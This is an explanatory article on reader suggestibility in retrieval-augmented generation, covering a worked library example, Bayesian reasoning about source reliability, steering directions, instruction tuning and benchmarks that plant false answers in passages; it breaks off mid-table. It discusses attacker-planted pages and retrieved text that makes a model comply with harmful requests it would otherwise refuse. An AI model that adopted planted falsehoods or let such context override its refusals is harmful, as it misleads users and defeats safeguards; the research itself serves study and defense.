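# Reader suggestibility in retrieval-augmented systems

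## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and when it should not

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever looks up passages for a question in a collection such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the web. A language model called the reader then receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. Assistants that search the web before replying work this way, as do tools for asking questions about a set of documents.

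Retrieval helps when the passages are good. When they are wrong, irrelevant, or labeled in a way that makes them look more authoritative than they are, the reader may still follow them and give an answer it should not. This tendency is called reader suggestibility.

### From question to answer

Systems separated retrieval from reading before today's language models existed. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Document Retriever", which fetched five articles from the more than five million in Wikipedia, and a "Document Reader", which scored stretches of text in those articles and returned the one it rated most likely to answer the question. The reader could only copy text, and it always returned something, whether or not the articles contained the answer.

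Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, replaced copying with writing and gave the method its present name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of a hundred words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. A companion network does the same for an incoming question. The retriever then finds the K chunks whose vectors best match the question's (K was five or ten in training). The system joins each chunk to the question and passes the pair to a second language model, which writes the answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum:

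p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and z runs over the K passages. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage. The second is the probability that the model writes y given x and z. Neither factor measures whether the passage is true. The retriever's weight reflects how well a passage matches the question, and a false passage can match very well.

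Current systems commonly drop the sum and put all the passages into a single prompt with the question and some instructions. Everything in the prompt besides the question and the instructions is the context. The reader in *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026), for instance, receives the question and a pool of numbered blocks of evidence, and has tools for reading further into a document but none for searching. With a single prompt, each passage's influence depends on the reader's inner workings, and there is no weight to look up.

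Other designs let the model decide when to search and what evidence to gather, as *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes in its review of earlier work. These designs still have a reading step, which is exposed to any earlier errors. If the retriever fetches a page about the wrong library and the reader repeats a date from it, each has made a mistake. Suggestibility concerns only the reader's mistake, so measuring it means holding the passages constant and observing how the reader uses them.

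### Why developers want a reader that follows its passages

A language model can answer many questions without a passage by using its parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2026) defines in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* as the knowledge encoded in a model's weights during training. An answer based only on parametric knowledge is called a closed-book answer.

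Lewis and colleagues added retrieval because parametric knowledge is hard to correct or extend, makes it hard to tell where an answer came from, and may lead a model that relies on it to invent things. A collection of documents is easier to update, since an operator can replace an old page with a new one without changing the model. The collection can also include private files that were never in the training data, and the answer can cite the passage it is based on so users can check it.

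A retrieval-augmented system works only if the reader relies on the retrieved passages over the model's memory when the two conflict. Suppose a model's training data gave a library's Saturday closing time as five o'clock, but the council has since changed it to one. The retriever finds the council's current page. If the reader still answers "five", the search was pointless, and citing the council's page makes the wrong answer look supported. Developers therefore have good reason to train and instruct readers to go by what the documents contain.

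The reader cannot directly tell which passages deserve trust. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption that retrieved evidence should help as a useful default for RAG, but one that becomes fragile when the evidence is wrong or an attacker has planted it. A passage that corrects an outdated memory looks much the same in a prompt as one that contradicts an accurate memory, because both disagree with what the model learned.

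Training can make the dilemma harder. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes training a model on passages that deliberately contradict its memory, so that it learns to rely on the passage. This makes sense when the model's knowledge is outdated, but it also appears to give the model practice in accepting false statements. Experiments would have to test whether learning to rely on passages also makes a model more likely to accept false ones.

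### One question under five contexts

The public library in the fictional town of Tarnwick opened in 1908. A user asks, "In what year did the Tarnwick public library open?" The right response depends on the context and on whether the model learned the year in training.

| Context | What the reader receives | Right response if the model knows the year | Right response if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
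| None | The question alone | 1908 | Say that it does not know |
| Right year | "The Tarnwick public library opened in 1908." | 1908, citing the passage | 1908, citing the passage |
| Library, no year | "The Tarnwick public library stands on Mill Street and lends 40,000 books a year." | 1908, without citing the passage | Say that the passage does not give the year |
| Wrong year | "The Tarnwick public library opened in 1921." | 1908, noting that the passage differs | Give 1921 only as the passage's date, or say that it cannot confirm it |
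| Wrong year, presented as authoritative | "Reference: The Tarnwick public library opened in 1921." | As for the wrong year without the label | As for the wrong year without the label |

The Mill Street passage is a distractor, a passage that does not contain the answer. Distractors may be random text or may share the question's topic, as this one does. A version that mentioned a fire at the library in 1934 would probably be a harder test, because it would contain a year that the reader could mistake for the answer. The table allows the reader to answer from memory here. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores irrelevant passages in a similar way, rewarding the reader for giving the same answer that it gave with no passage. Whether a system should answer from memory depends on what it is for. A law firm might want answers only from its own files, and its system should then respond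 to the Mill Street passage by saying that the files do not give the year, even if the model could supply it from memory.

The hardest case to judge is a passage that gives the wrong year, 1921 instead of 1908. The passage is misleading because it states or supports a false answer, but it is also sufficient context because it holds enough information for a definite answer, true or not. If the reader never learned the correct date, nothing in the prompt marks 1921 as an error, and a careful human given only that sentence would be misled too. The best the reader can do is attribute the date to the passage. If the reader did learn 1908 in training but answers 1921, the passage caused the error. Researchers therefore often count only the questions that the reader answers correctly closed-book, without the passage. The reader's context bias is the rate at which it gives the context's false answer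 to those questions. This restriction is imperfect because one correct closed-book answer may be a lucky guess, particularly when the reader is choosing from a short list of options.

Anyone can type the word "Reference:" in the last row, and it adds no evidence, so it should change nothing. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, test the effect of such labels by putting the same false assertion behind "Reference:", "Example:" and others. A passage with an unearned label is one kind of misframed context, which is context whose label, source, order or repetition gives it a standing its content does not earn. Three websites that copied the same wrong date from each other would be another. However, if the operator's software checks where each document came from and reliably marks the ones from the town archive,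 the mark is evidence and the reader should give it some weight.

Real searches also return passages that fit none of the five rows. "The Tarnwick library moved to its present building in 1921" may be true, but a reader that answers 1921 is still wrong. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, call such a passage out-of-scope because it states a fact about a different time, place or entity from the one in the question. They argue that following a passage helps only if it is true and applies to the question.

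A search may return one page that dates an event to 1908 and another that dates it to 1921. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) write in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that it remains unclear how models should handle such disagreements, and they propose a different behaviour for each type of conflict. When the question asks only for the date and the reader cannot tell which is right, giving both years with their sources seems safest.

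### False, unsupported and harmful answers

A reader can go wrong by giving a false, unsupported or harmful answer, and an answer can have one of these faults without the others. The answer "1921" is false. An unsupported answer is one that the evidence does not justify, and it may happen to be true. Suppose the reader has only the Mill Street passage and no memory of the date, guesses 1908 and cites the passage. The year is right, but a user who follows the citation will find nothing about it, and the reader's next guess will probably be wrong.

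A harmful answer can be true and well supported. Accurate instructions for making a poison, for example, are worse than inaccurate ones. A reader is suggestible here if it refuses such a request when the prompt contains nothing else, but complies when the prompt also includes a few retrieved pages of chemistry.

Abstention here means declining because the evidence does not support an answer, and safety refusal means declining because the request is harmful. The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for both. In its framework, a system scores whether anyone could answer the query, how confident the model is in its response, and how well both the query and the response fit human values. The system declines outright if any of these scores is zero. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses "selective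 refusal" for declining when the context is flawed, which is abstention in the sense used here. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) draws the distinction in its title and sorts refusals by their grounds.

Context should affect the two kinds of refusal differently. A reader that has abstained on the Tarnwick question should answer as soon as it receives a good passage with the year. A page of chemistry does not make the request for a poison any safer, because the harm lies in what the user could do with the answer. In a single count of refusals, a reader that reliably turns down harmful requests could also look careful about evidence while guessing at every date.

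A model makes a false abstention when it knows the year, or has the correct passage in its prompt, and still says that it cannot tell. This error is closely related to ignoring good evidence, which is the opposite fault from suggestibility. Hagström and colleagues note that a model can fail either way, by being distracted by irrelevant passages or by ignoring relevant ones that contradict its outdated knowledge. A reader that ignored every passage would not be suggestible, but retrieval would not improve its answers.

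### Suggestibility as a difference

A wrong answer does not by itself show that a passage misled the reader, because the reader might have answered 1921 without it. Even when the answer is right, the reader may not have weighed the passage well. Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on knowledge conflict that it may have spotted the error, ignored the passage or repeated what it had memorised.

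Suggestibility is therefore a difference between contexts for the same question. If q is the question, a an answer the reader should not give, c the context under test and c₀ the comparison context (which may be empty), then

suggestibility = P(a | q, c) − P(a | q, c₀)

Suppose a reader outputs 1921 in 2 of 100 runs with no passage, and in 60 of 100 runs with a passage that wrongly gives that year. The passage has raised the rate of that answer by 58 percentage points. A researcher can average such differences over many questions. The same calculation works for a harmful answer, or for a guess where the reader should have abstained.

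An experiment that asks the same reader the same question with different contexts has a paired design. The pairing holds constant both the difficulty of the question and what the model learned about it in training. The rest of the prompt has to stay constant too. Wang and colleagues, for example, send each version as a separate request with no shared conversation history and keep the wording and the order of the answer options the same.

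The effect a pair measures depends on which two contexts it contains. For Tarnwick, comparing the wrong-year passage with no passage measures the whole effect of supplying that passage. Comparing it with the Mill Street passage comes closer to measuring the effect of the false date, because both passages give the reader some text about the library. Adding only "Reference:" isolates the effect of the label. Any such experiment should also include the passage with the right year, to check that the reader can use good evidence.

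Papers use several other names for this behaviour or closely related ones. "Context-following" is the broadest term and applies whether the behaviour helps or harms. Chen and colleagues use "context compliance" more narrowly, for cases where the context controls the answer even though it conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Zhu and colleagues count an "adoption" whenever the reader outputs the wrong option they planted. An adoption rate describes one context, so measuring suggestibility requires comparing two adoption rates, or one rate with a baseline.

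*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's "susceptibility" as its average persuasion score over many contexts. The persuasion score measures how far a context shifts the probabilities of all the possible answers to the question (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with the context and without it). Susceptibility includes every shift, even one from a wrong answer to the right one, so a reader that learned the library's date from a good passage would score as susceptible without having been suggestible. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead measures movement toward a chosen target, which comes closer to suggestibility when that target is an answer the reader should not give.

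## Theory: how far a passage should move an answer

How far a passage should move an answer depends on how sure the reader was beforehand and how reliable the passage's source is. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two. The rule is a useful standard for a language model's answers even if the model does not calculate this way.

### The Tarnwick passage under Bayes' rule

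Suppose that before seeing any passage, the reader assigns a probability of 0.90 to 1908 (answer A), 0.02 to 1921 (answer B) and 0.08 to nine other years combined. It then receives a passage from a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the ten wrong years at random. The passage gives 1921.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that the source would name 1921 if that answer were true. If the library opened in 1921, that chance is 0.80. If it opened in 1908, the source must have made a mistake and picked 1921 out of ten wrong years, which has a chance of 0.20 / 10 = 0.02. The chance is also 0.02 for each of the other years.

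- 1908: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.0180
- 1921: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0160
- Other years: 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0356, gives about 0.51 for 1908, 0.45 for 1921 and 0.04 for the rest. A single passage from a fairly good source has moved 1921 from very unlikely to nearly as likely as 1908. A reader is still right to answer 1908, but only by a small margin, and it should also mention 1921.

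The odds of 1921 against 1908 start at 1 to 45, and the passage multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. With these starting odds, 1921 becomes the better answer once the source is right more than about 82% of the time. The table gives the result for several kinds of evidence that all name 1921.

| What the reader receives | 1908 | 1921 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
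| One source, right 80% of the time | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| One source, right 95% of the time | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Two independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 0.03 | 0.97 | under 0.01 |
| Five copies of one page from a source right 80% of the time | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| One source, right 80% of the time, whose errors all give 1921 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Following a passage can therefore be rational even when the passage is wrong. The library opened in 1908, but a reader with these starting beliefs and a source that is right 95% of the time should answer 1921. That false answer is a mistake of judgment only if the reader had reason to trust its memory over the source.

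A reader with a stronger memory, which starts with a probability of 0.99 on 1908 and only 0.001 on 1921, should keep 1908 even against the 95% source, at odds of about five to one. A reader that starts with equal probabilities on all eleven years should put 0.80 on 1921 after reading the 80% source, because the source's record is its only evidence.

Two sources that make their errors independently are unlikely to give the same wrong year, so their agreement is strong evidence. Copies of one page agree whether or not the original was right, so a second copy adds no evidence. A reader that becomes more confident with each copy is counting the same evidence again, and experiments on repetition are informative because they can reveal this error.

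The last row of the table matters for web search because an attacker who plants a page chooses the false answer, and a popular misconception appears in the same form on many sites. If a source always gives 1921 when it is wrong, seeing 1921 is weak evidence even though the source is usually right. In practice, the prompt seldom contains these reliabilities, so the reader has to estimate them from the text, the name of the site and whatever it learned in training.

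### Two scores for movement

The persuasion score of Du and colleagues, their measure of how far a context moves a model's answers, has this formula for a context c and a question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

For each possible answer a, the formula divides its probability under this context by its baseline probability, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the probability under this context. The score is the sum of these terms over all answers, and it is zero when the context leaves every probability at its baseline. The baseline p(a | q) is the model's answer distribution averaged over all the contexts in the experiment, which may differ from its closed-book distribution.

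The susceptibility score of a question about a particular entity, such as a person or a town, averages these scores and weights each context by how probable it is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

This average equals the drop in uncertainty about the model's answer from knowing which context it received. At the upper limit, the context completely determines the answer.

Neither score measures whether the shift was justified. If the closed-book probabilities are the baseline, the 80% source in the table has a persuasion score of about 1.08 nats (using natural logarithms). The score would be the same if an anonymous forum post, which might deserve much less trust, had caused the same shift in the reader's probabilities.

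The scores are still useful for testing whether models' answers move more where Bayes' rule implies they should. Du and colleagues tested six models from the Pythia family on 122 kinds of fact, using real and invented entities. For at least 95% of the open-ended questions in every model, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than contexts that did not. In the one model they examined closely, entities that appeared often in the training data had lower susceptibility scores. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if frequent exposure makes a memory more accurate, though popular errors may also appear often in the training data.

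Newer models show this pattern only in some conditions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 questions and sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer at least 94% of the time even for the most-viewed third. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave it noticeably less often for famous subjects, 72% of the time compared with 95% for obscure ones.

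Then he let each model answer first, showed it the false sentence in the next turn, and said that a new source disagreed. Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of the obscure subjects but 72% of the famous ones, and GPT-5.5's rates were almost identical. Gemini still switched nearly every time. For most of these models, the strength of their memory seems to affect the result when their own answer is already in the conversation, but to have little effect when a bare sentence comes first. However, page views are only a rough proxy for certainty, and the models answered just 40% to 62% of the questions correctly with no passage.

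### Fidelity or truth

Researchers disagree about what a reader should do when a passage contradicts its memory, and the same behaviour is sometimes called a failure in one paper and a success in another. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, gave models fictional passages and treated a failure to answer from them as a deficiency. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, inserted false sentences, such as one calling Lionel Messi a basketball player, and treated falling back on memory as the calibrated response. Benchmarks also differ on whether a model should follow the passage or its memory.

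The case for fidelity is that an operator or user chose the text for a reason. Someone who asks what a contract requires wants the terms of that contract, not those of a typical one. Goyal and colleagues also point to instructions that call for something unusual, such as ending the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". A model that answers "fonder" has failed at a simple request. The case for truth is that a user may be asking about the world and have no interest in what a particular web page contains. If the page is false, fidelity to it only gives the user the same error with a citation.

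Much of this dispute goes away once the question is specified. For the same leaflet, the questions "What year does this leaflet give?" and "What year did the library open?" can have different correct answers. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a newspaper opinion piece, where summarising the argument requires close attention to the text and criticising it requires outside knowledge. Goyal and colleagues likewise accept that the best balance varies with the application.

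Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, turned this idea into a test with three instructions. Under "context-exclusive", the reader must answer only from the passages and say it does not know if they don't contain the answer. Under "context-first", it uses the passages when they are relevant and its memory when they are not. Under "memory-first", it answers from memory unless it is uncertain. With the passage that misdates the Tarnwick library, the correct answer is 1921 under the first two instructions and 1908 under the third. With the Mill Street passage, the correct answer is "I don't know" under the first instruction and 1908 under the other two.

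They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with passages that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. A model passed a question only if it answered correctly under every instruction with every kind of passage, and no model passed half the questions on any dataset. This is a harsh measure, since a model that was right 90% of the time in each of the nine combinations, with independent errors, would pass only 39%. More tellingly, when passages contradicted memory, changing the instruction to context-exclusive, a request for fidelity to the passage, raised Qwen's accuracy by almost 20% and lowered Llama's by up to 10.2%.

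More recent models react strongly to such instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave his five models the same 100 questions and false sentences under two opposite instructions. When told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. The results under the first instruction are not evidence of suggestibility, because it asked for the document's answer. The results under the second are better evidence, especially for Llama and DeepSeek, although some of the false answers will have been to questions the model could not answer from memory.

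Even this comparison needs careful scoring. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) warns that opposite instructions also change the format of the answers, so a scorer that handles one format better than the other cannot measure the change in reliance. Jeripity Venkata scored replies by searching them for the expected names. A reply that gives the document's answer and then corrects it contains both names, so a simple search could misclassify it.

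The same paper traces a middle position to Huang and colleagues, who call it "situated faithfulness." On this view, the reader should trust the context when it has good reason to. This is close to the Bayesian standard, and it again requires the reader to estimate reliability. It also doesn't cover the case where a user wants the document's claim whether or not it is true. For a plain factual question with no instruction about sources, though, it seems the most defensible of the three positions.

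Developers' written norms cover commands in retrieved text more fully than false statements. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec gives instructions in attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its model, Claude, should treat instructions in documents and search results as information and use judgment about such inputs. These rules clearly cover a web page that orders the model to send an email. But if the page contains the sentence "The library opened in 1921," treating it as information still leaves the model to decide whether to believe it.

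### A direction inside the model

Minder and colleagues looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from context or from memory. They gave the model a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. If the statement is "The capital of France is London", the right answer is Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. After training on examples of the task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model got about 90% to 95% of pairs right.

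A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector of numbers. Minder and colleagues ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied parts of the computation from one run into the other. Copying from layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. They then searched the running vector after layer 16 for a single direction, a line through the space of possible vectors, that carried the choice. If h is the running vector and u is a vector of length one along that direction, they replaced h with

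h′ = h − (u · h)u + k·u

The middle term removes the existing component along the direction, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value k. The experimenters set k to +6 for context and −6 for memory. With the written instruction deleted from the prompt, this change alone produced the right pair of answers 83% of the time.

The same direction also worked in the Llama model without the special training. It gave 73% with no examples in the prompt, well above what the model managed from written instructions. Minder and colleagues found corresponding directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models. This is good evidence that these models can already switch between the two sources, and that the extra training mostly taught them to use the switch. It is not evidence that the switch responds to truth, because the experimenter supplies k and the method doesn't check whether London or Paris is correct.

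In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tried the direction on other tasks. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to count a row of identical letters, where it tends to give a round number, and to form acronyms, where it tends to give a common word. Steering away from these tendencies, which should have helped, lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms. Other steering strengths also lowered it. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy to 49% on counting and 46% on acronyms.

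This result limits the claim but does not refute it. In the capital-city task, the model can copy the answer from the context, whereas a row of 23 letters does not contain the number 23. Minder and colleagues found that steering worked better when the context stated the answer outright. The direction probably controls whether the model uses the answer in the passage or the one in memory. A preference for round numbers may be a different kind of prior.

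*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) uses auxiliary models with an adjustable setting to make Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 more or less sensitive to context. Pandere and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a prompt. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters without instruction tuning, switching off the five heads that most favoured the context cut the rate of following a false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points. Switching off random heads in the later layers had almost no effect.

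### How instruction tuning changes the balance

Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Goyal and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters throughout this stage, on three common datasets, using passages that contradicted well-known facts. Reliance on the passages rose at first, as one would expect, but then fell. For Llama 2 it went from 30% to 60% and back to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve.

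They tested several explanations by changing the training data:

- New facts learned during tuning might have displaced the passages. Removing the examples about countries and capitals did not prevent the drop on questions about capitals.
- Too many examples might have had no passage at all. Training only on examples with one still produced the drop.
- Some passages might have been redundant, because the model could already produce the answer without them. Removing the quarter of examples that the model found easiest to answer without the passage almost eliminated the drop.

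The third result fits an account of how training proceeds. Early on, the model does worst on examples where only the passage contains the answer, so these produce the largest corrections to its weights and train it to use the passage. Once it does well on them, their corrections shrink, and examples where the passage is redundant begin to dominate. A passage about Messi's career doesn't help a model that has already memorized which country he plays for, so the model can improve on that example by relying on its memory.

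Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer model with simplified data. They tracked the share

M = p(passage's answer) / [ p(passage's answer) + p(memory's answer) ]

and showed that, under their assumptions, it is higher after the first training step than either before it or after the second. The proof shows that the mechanism can produce a rise and fall. The filtering experiments are the better evidence that it does so in full-sized models.

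Later work supports parts of this finding. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models lost some of their ability to extract information from text supplied by the user. In an earlier version (2024), they reported that examples that depend on such text were rare in all three tuning datasets they examined. They measured how well models find and use information, and a model can get worse at this without coming to prefer its memory when the two conflict.

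Pandere and colleagues came closer to a replication by comparing three newer models before and after instruction tuning. When a single sentence made a false claim, the untuned models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. The researchers did not test intermediate stages, so their result is relevant to the fall but cannot confirm the rise before it. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, which suggests that tuning adjusted existing mechanisms.

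The training account gives no reason to expect a model that follows fewer false passages to be better at telling them from true ones. On that account, the model learns to rely on its memory because its memory is often sufficient, so it would also resist a passage that corrects an outdated fact. Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Pandere and colleagues tested true corrections alongside the false claims, so their results don't show whether a model has become more discerning or just resists passages in general.

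The protection also mostly failed when Pandere and colleagues expanded the same false claim into a few coherent sentences, with an invented basketball career for Messi. The tuned models then followed it 88% to 99% of the time. The resistance to single sentences may not extend to larger models, since four of the five that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted a single false sentence almost every time. The two studies used different facts, prompts and model sizes, any of which could explain the difference in their results.

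## Experiments that plant a false answer in the context

Researchers often study suggestibility by putting a false answer into a passage themselves, so that they know where the error is. For the Tarnwick library, the procedure is:

1. Ask for the opening year with no passage, and record the closed-book answer.
2. Take a passage that correctly gives 1908 and change the year to 1921 throughout.
3. Ask again, in a fresh conversation, with the altered passage.
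4. Count a switch if the closed-book answer was 1908 and the new answer is 1921.

The context bias is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book on which the reader switches to the planted answer. Some replies will give neither the correct year nor the planted one. A good experiment counts those separately and tests the reader with the unaltered passage too. Some tests, such as GRAB-RAG, also let the reader abstain.

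### From swapped names to coherent falsehoods

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the second step with a method called entity substitution. They chose questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917.

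Their main readers were T5 models, small by today's standards, which they trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage at a time. These readers often failed to give the substituted answer. One trained on Natural Questions, a widely used question set, rarely gave it more than half the time and kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A reader trained on questions about news articles kept the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Many of the remaining replies matched neither answer.

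Longpre and colleagues summarised this behaviour in a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the reader kept the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gave the substitute. A reader with 20% original answers, 50% substitutes and 30% other answers has a ratio of 0.29, which leaves out the 30%. A second limitation, which Du and colleagues point out, is that a ratio near zero may mean either that the reader follows passages or that it never knew the original answer. This problem could also affect the results of Longpre and colleagues, because they selected questions that the reader answered correctly with the original passage supplied, and a reader can do that without remembering the answer.

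Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) seemed to reverse this result. It took the answer a model gave from memory, chose a rival answer, and had ChatGPT write evidence for the rival. For example, if the model named Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's chief scientist, ChatGPT made up support for Jeff Dean. When this evidence was coherent, models readily switched to the rival answer.

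The passages probably explain part of the difference. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so the details around "Taiwan" still fit Germany. When Longpre and colleagues graded samples by hand, they judged 84% of the same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. Evidence written from scratch doesn't have this mismatch. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also substituted answers, but took them from datasets that list alternative answers to the same questions, which made the false answers more realistic.

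The readers' training also matters. The T5 models had trained on questions much like those in the test, and they kept the original answer most often on questions from the training data. Retrieved passages sometimes lack the answer, which encourages a model to memorise it during training. Longpre and colleagues found that the quality of retrieval during training affected memorisation, and training on altered passages almost eliminated it. The 2021 and 2023 experiments used different readers and different passages, so comparing them does not show how much each contributed. Pandere and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a few coherent ones in the same models, which gives better evidence that fuller, more coherent text has an effect of its own.

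### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) pairs each of over 1,200 questions, from six domains, with a document that contains the answer. It varies how wrong the planted answer is. It also includes questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, so a reader cannot do well by ignoring passages.

| Domain | Questions | How the planted answers differ from the true one |
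|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | Multiplied by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 |
| News | 238 | The same ten factors |
| Olympic records | 191 | The same ten factors |
| Years | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years in either direction |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant and comical changes |
| Places | 200 | Slight, significant and comical changes |

For names, a slight change might turn Bob Green into Rob Greene, a significant one into Bilgorn Grevalle and a comical one into Blob Lawnface. If r(q) is the closed-book answer and r(q|c) the answer with context c, the three measures are:

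- context bias = P(r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right)
- prior bias = P(r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong)
- accuracy = P(r(q|c) is right, given that c or r(q) is right)

Newer models have replaced all six that Wu and colleagues tested, so the results describe the readers of 2024. The first three columns of numbers cover cases where the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong.

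| Model | Gave the false answer | Kept the right answer | Gave neither | Published context bias | Published prior bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.743 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 0.201 | 0.025 | 0.658 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 0.245 | 0.037 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 0.264 | 0.021 | 0.500 |
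| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 0.313 | 0.028 | 0.539 |

The published biases are lower than their definitions imply. In every row, the context bias is half the rate in the first column, allowing for rounding. The published figures therefore seem to be shares of a pool in which the model's memory is right in half the cases and the passage is right in the other half. As a share of the questions each model knew, context bias ranges from 31% for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5. The paper's headline figure of over 60% is also a share of known questions.

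All six models were far more likely to replace a wrong remembered answer with a right one from the passage than the reverse. When their memory was wrong and the passage was right, they used the passage 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. But the rates for right and wrong passages come from different questions, and a model's memory is likely to be weaker on the questions it gets wrong. A reader that could not tell true passages from false ones could produce the same pattern by relying more on the passage when its memory is weak.

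Models gave the planted answer less often the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and the correct answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o repeated a planted dose of 45 mg, but when the document said 300 mg, it gave the same wrong answer of 20 mg that it had given with no document. At the same degree of error, Claude Opus followed false documents 30% less than GPT-4o.

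Confidence had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens in its closed-book answer, which they could obtain for three models. For every 10 percentage points of higher confidence, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the domain. Both trends are in the direction Bayes' rule implies, but the effect of confidence is modest. Even on the steepest slope, going from zero to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points.

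GPT-4 also followed documents less when told it could use reasonable judgment than when told to adhere to them strictly, and its confidence had a larger effect under the looser prompt. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o gave the planted answer in 38% of the cases where it knew the correct one, down from 58% with one document in the same run. Claude Opus's rate fell from 29% to 24%, but its use of correct documents also fell, from 90% to 78%, so some of its apparent resistance came from using the context less overall.

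### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, giving them three passages at a time. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the misleading ones to contradict the known answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. Yigit-Sert prompted the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

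The main measure is the parametric override rate, the share of questions a model answered correctly from memory that it gets wrong when it is given passages. GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly from memory, and Llama answered 49.

| Passages | GPT-4o override rate | Llama 3.1 override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
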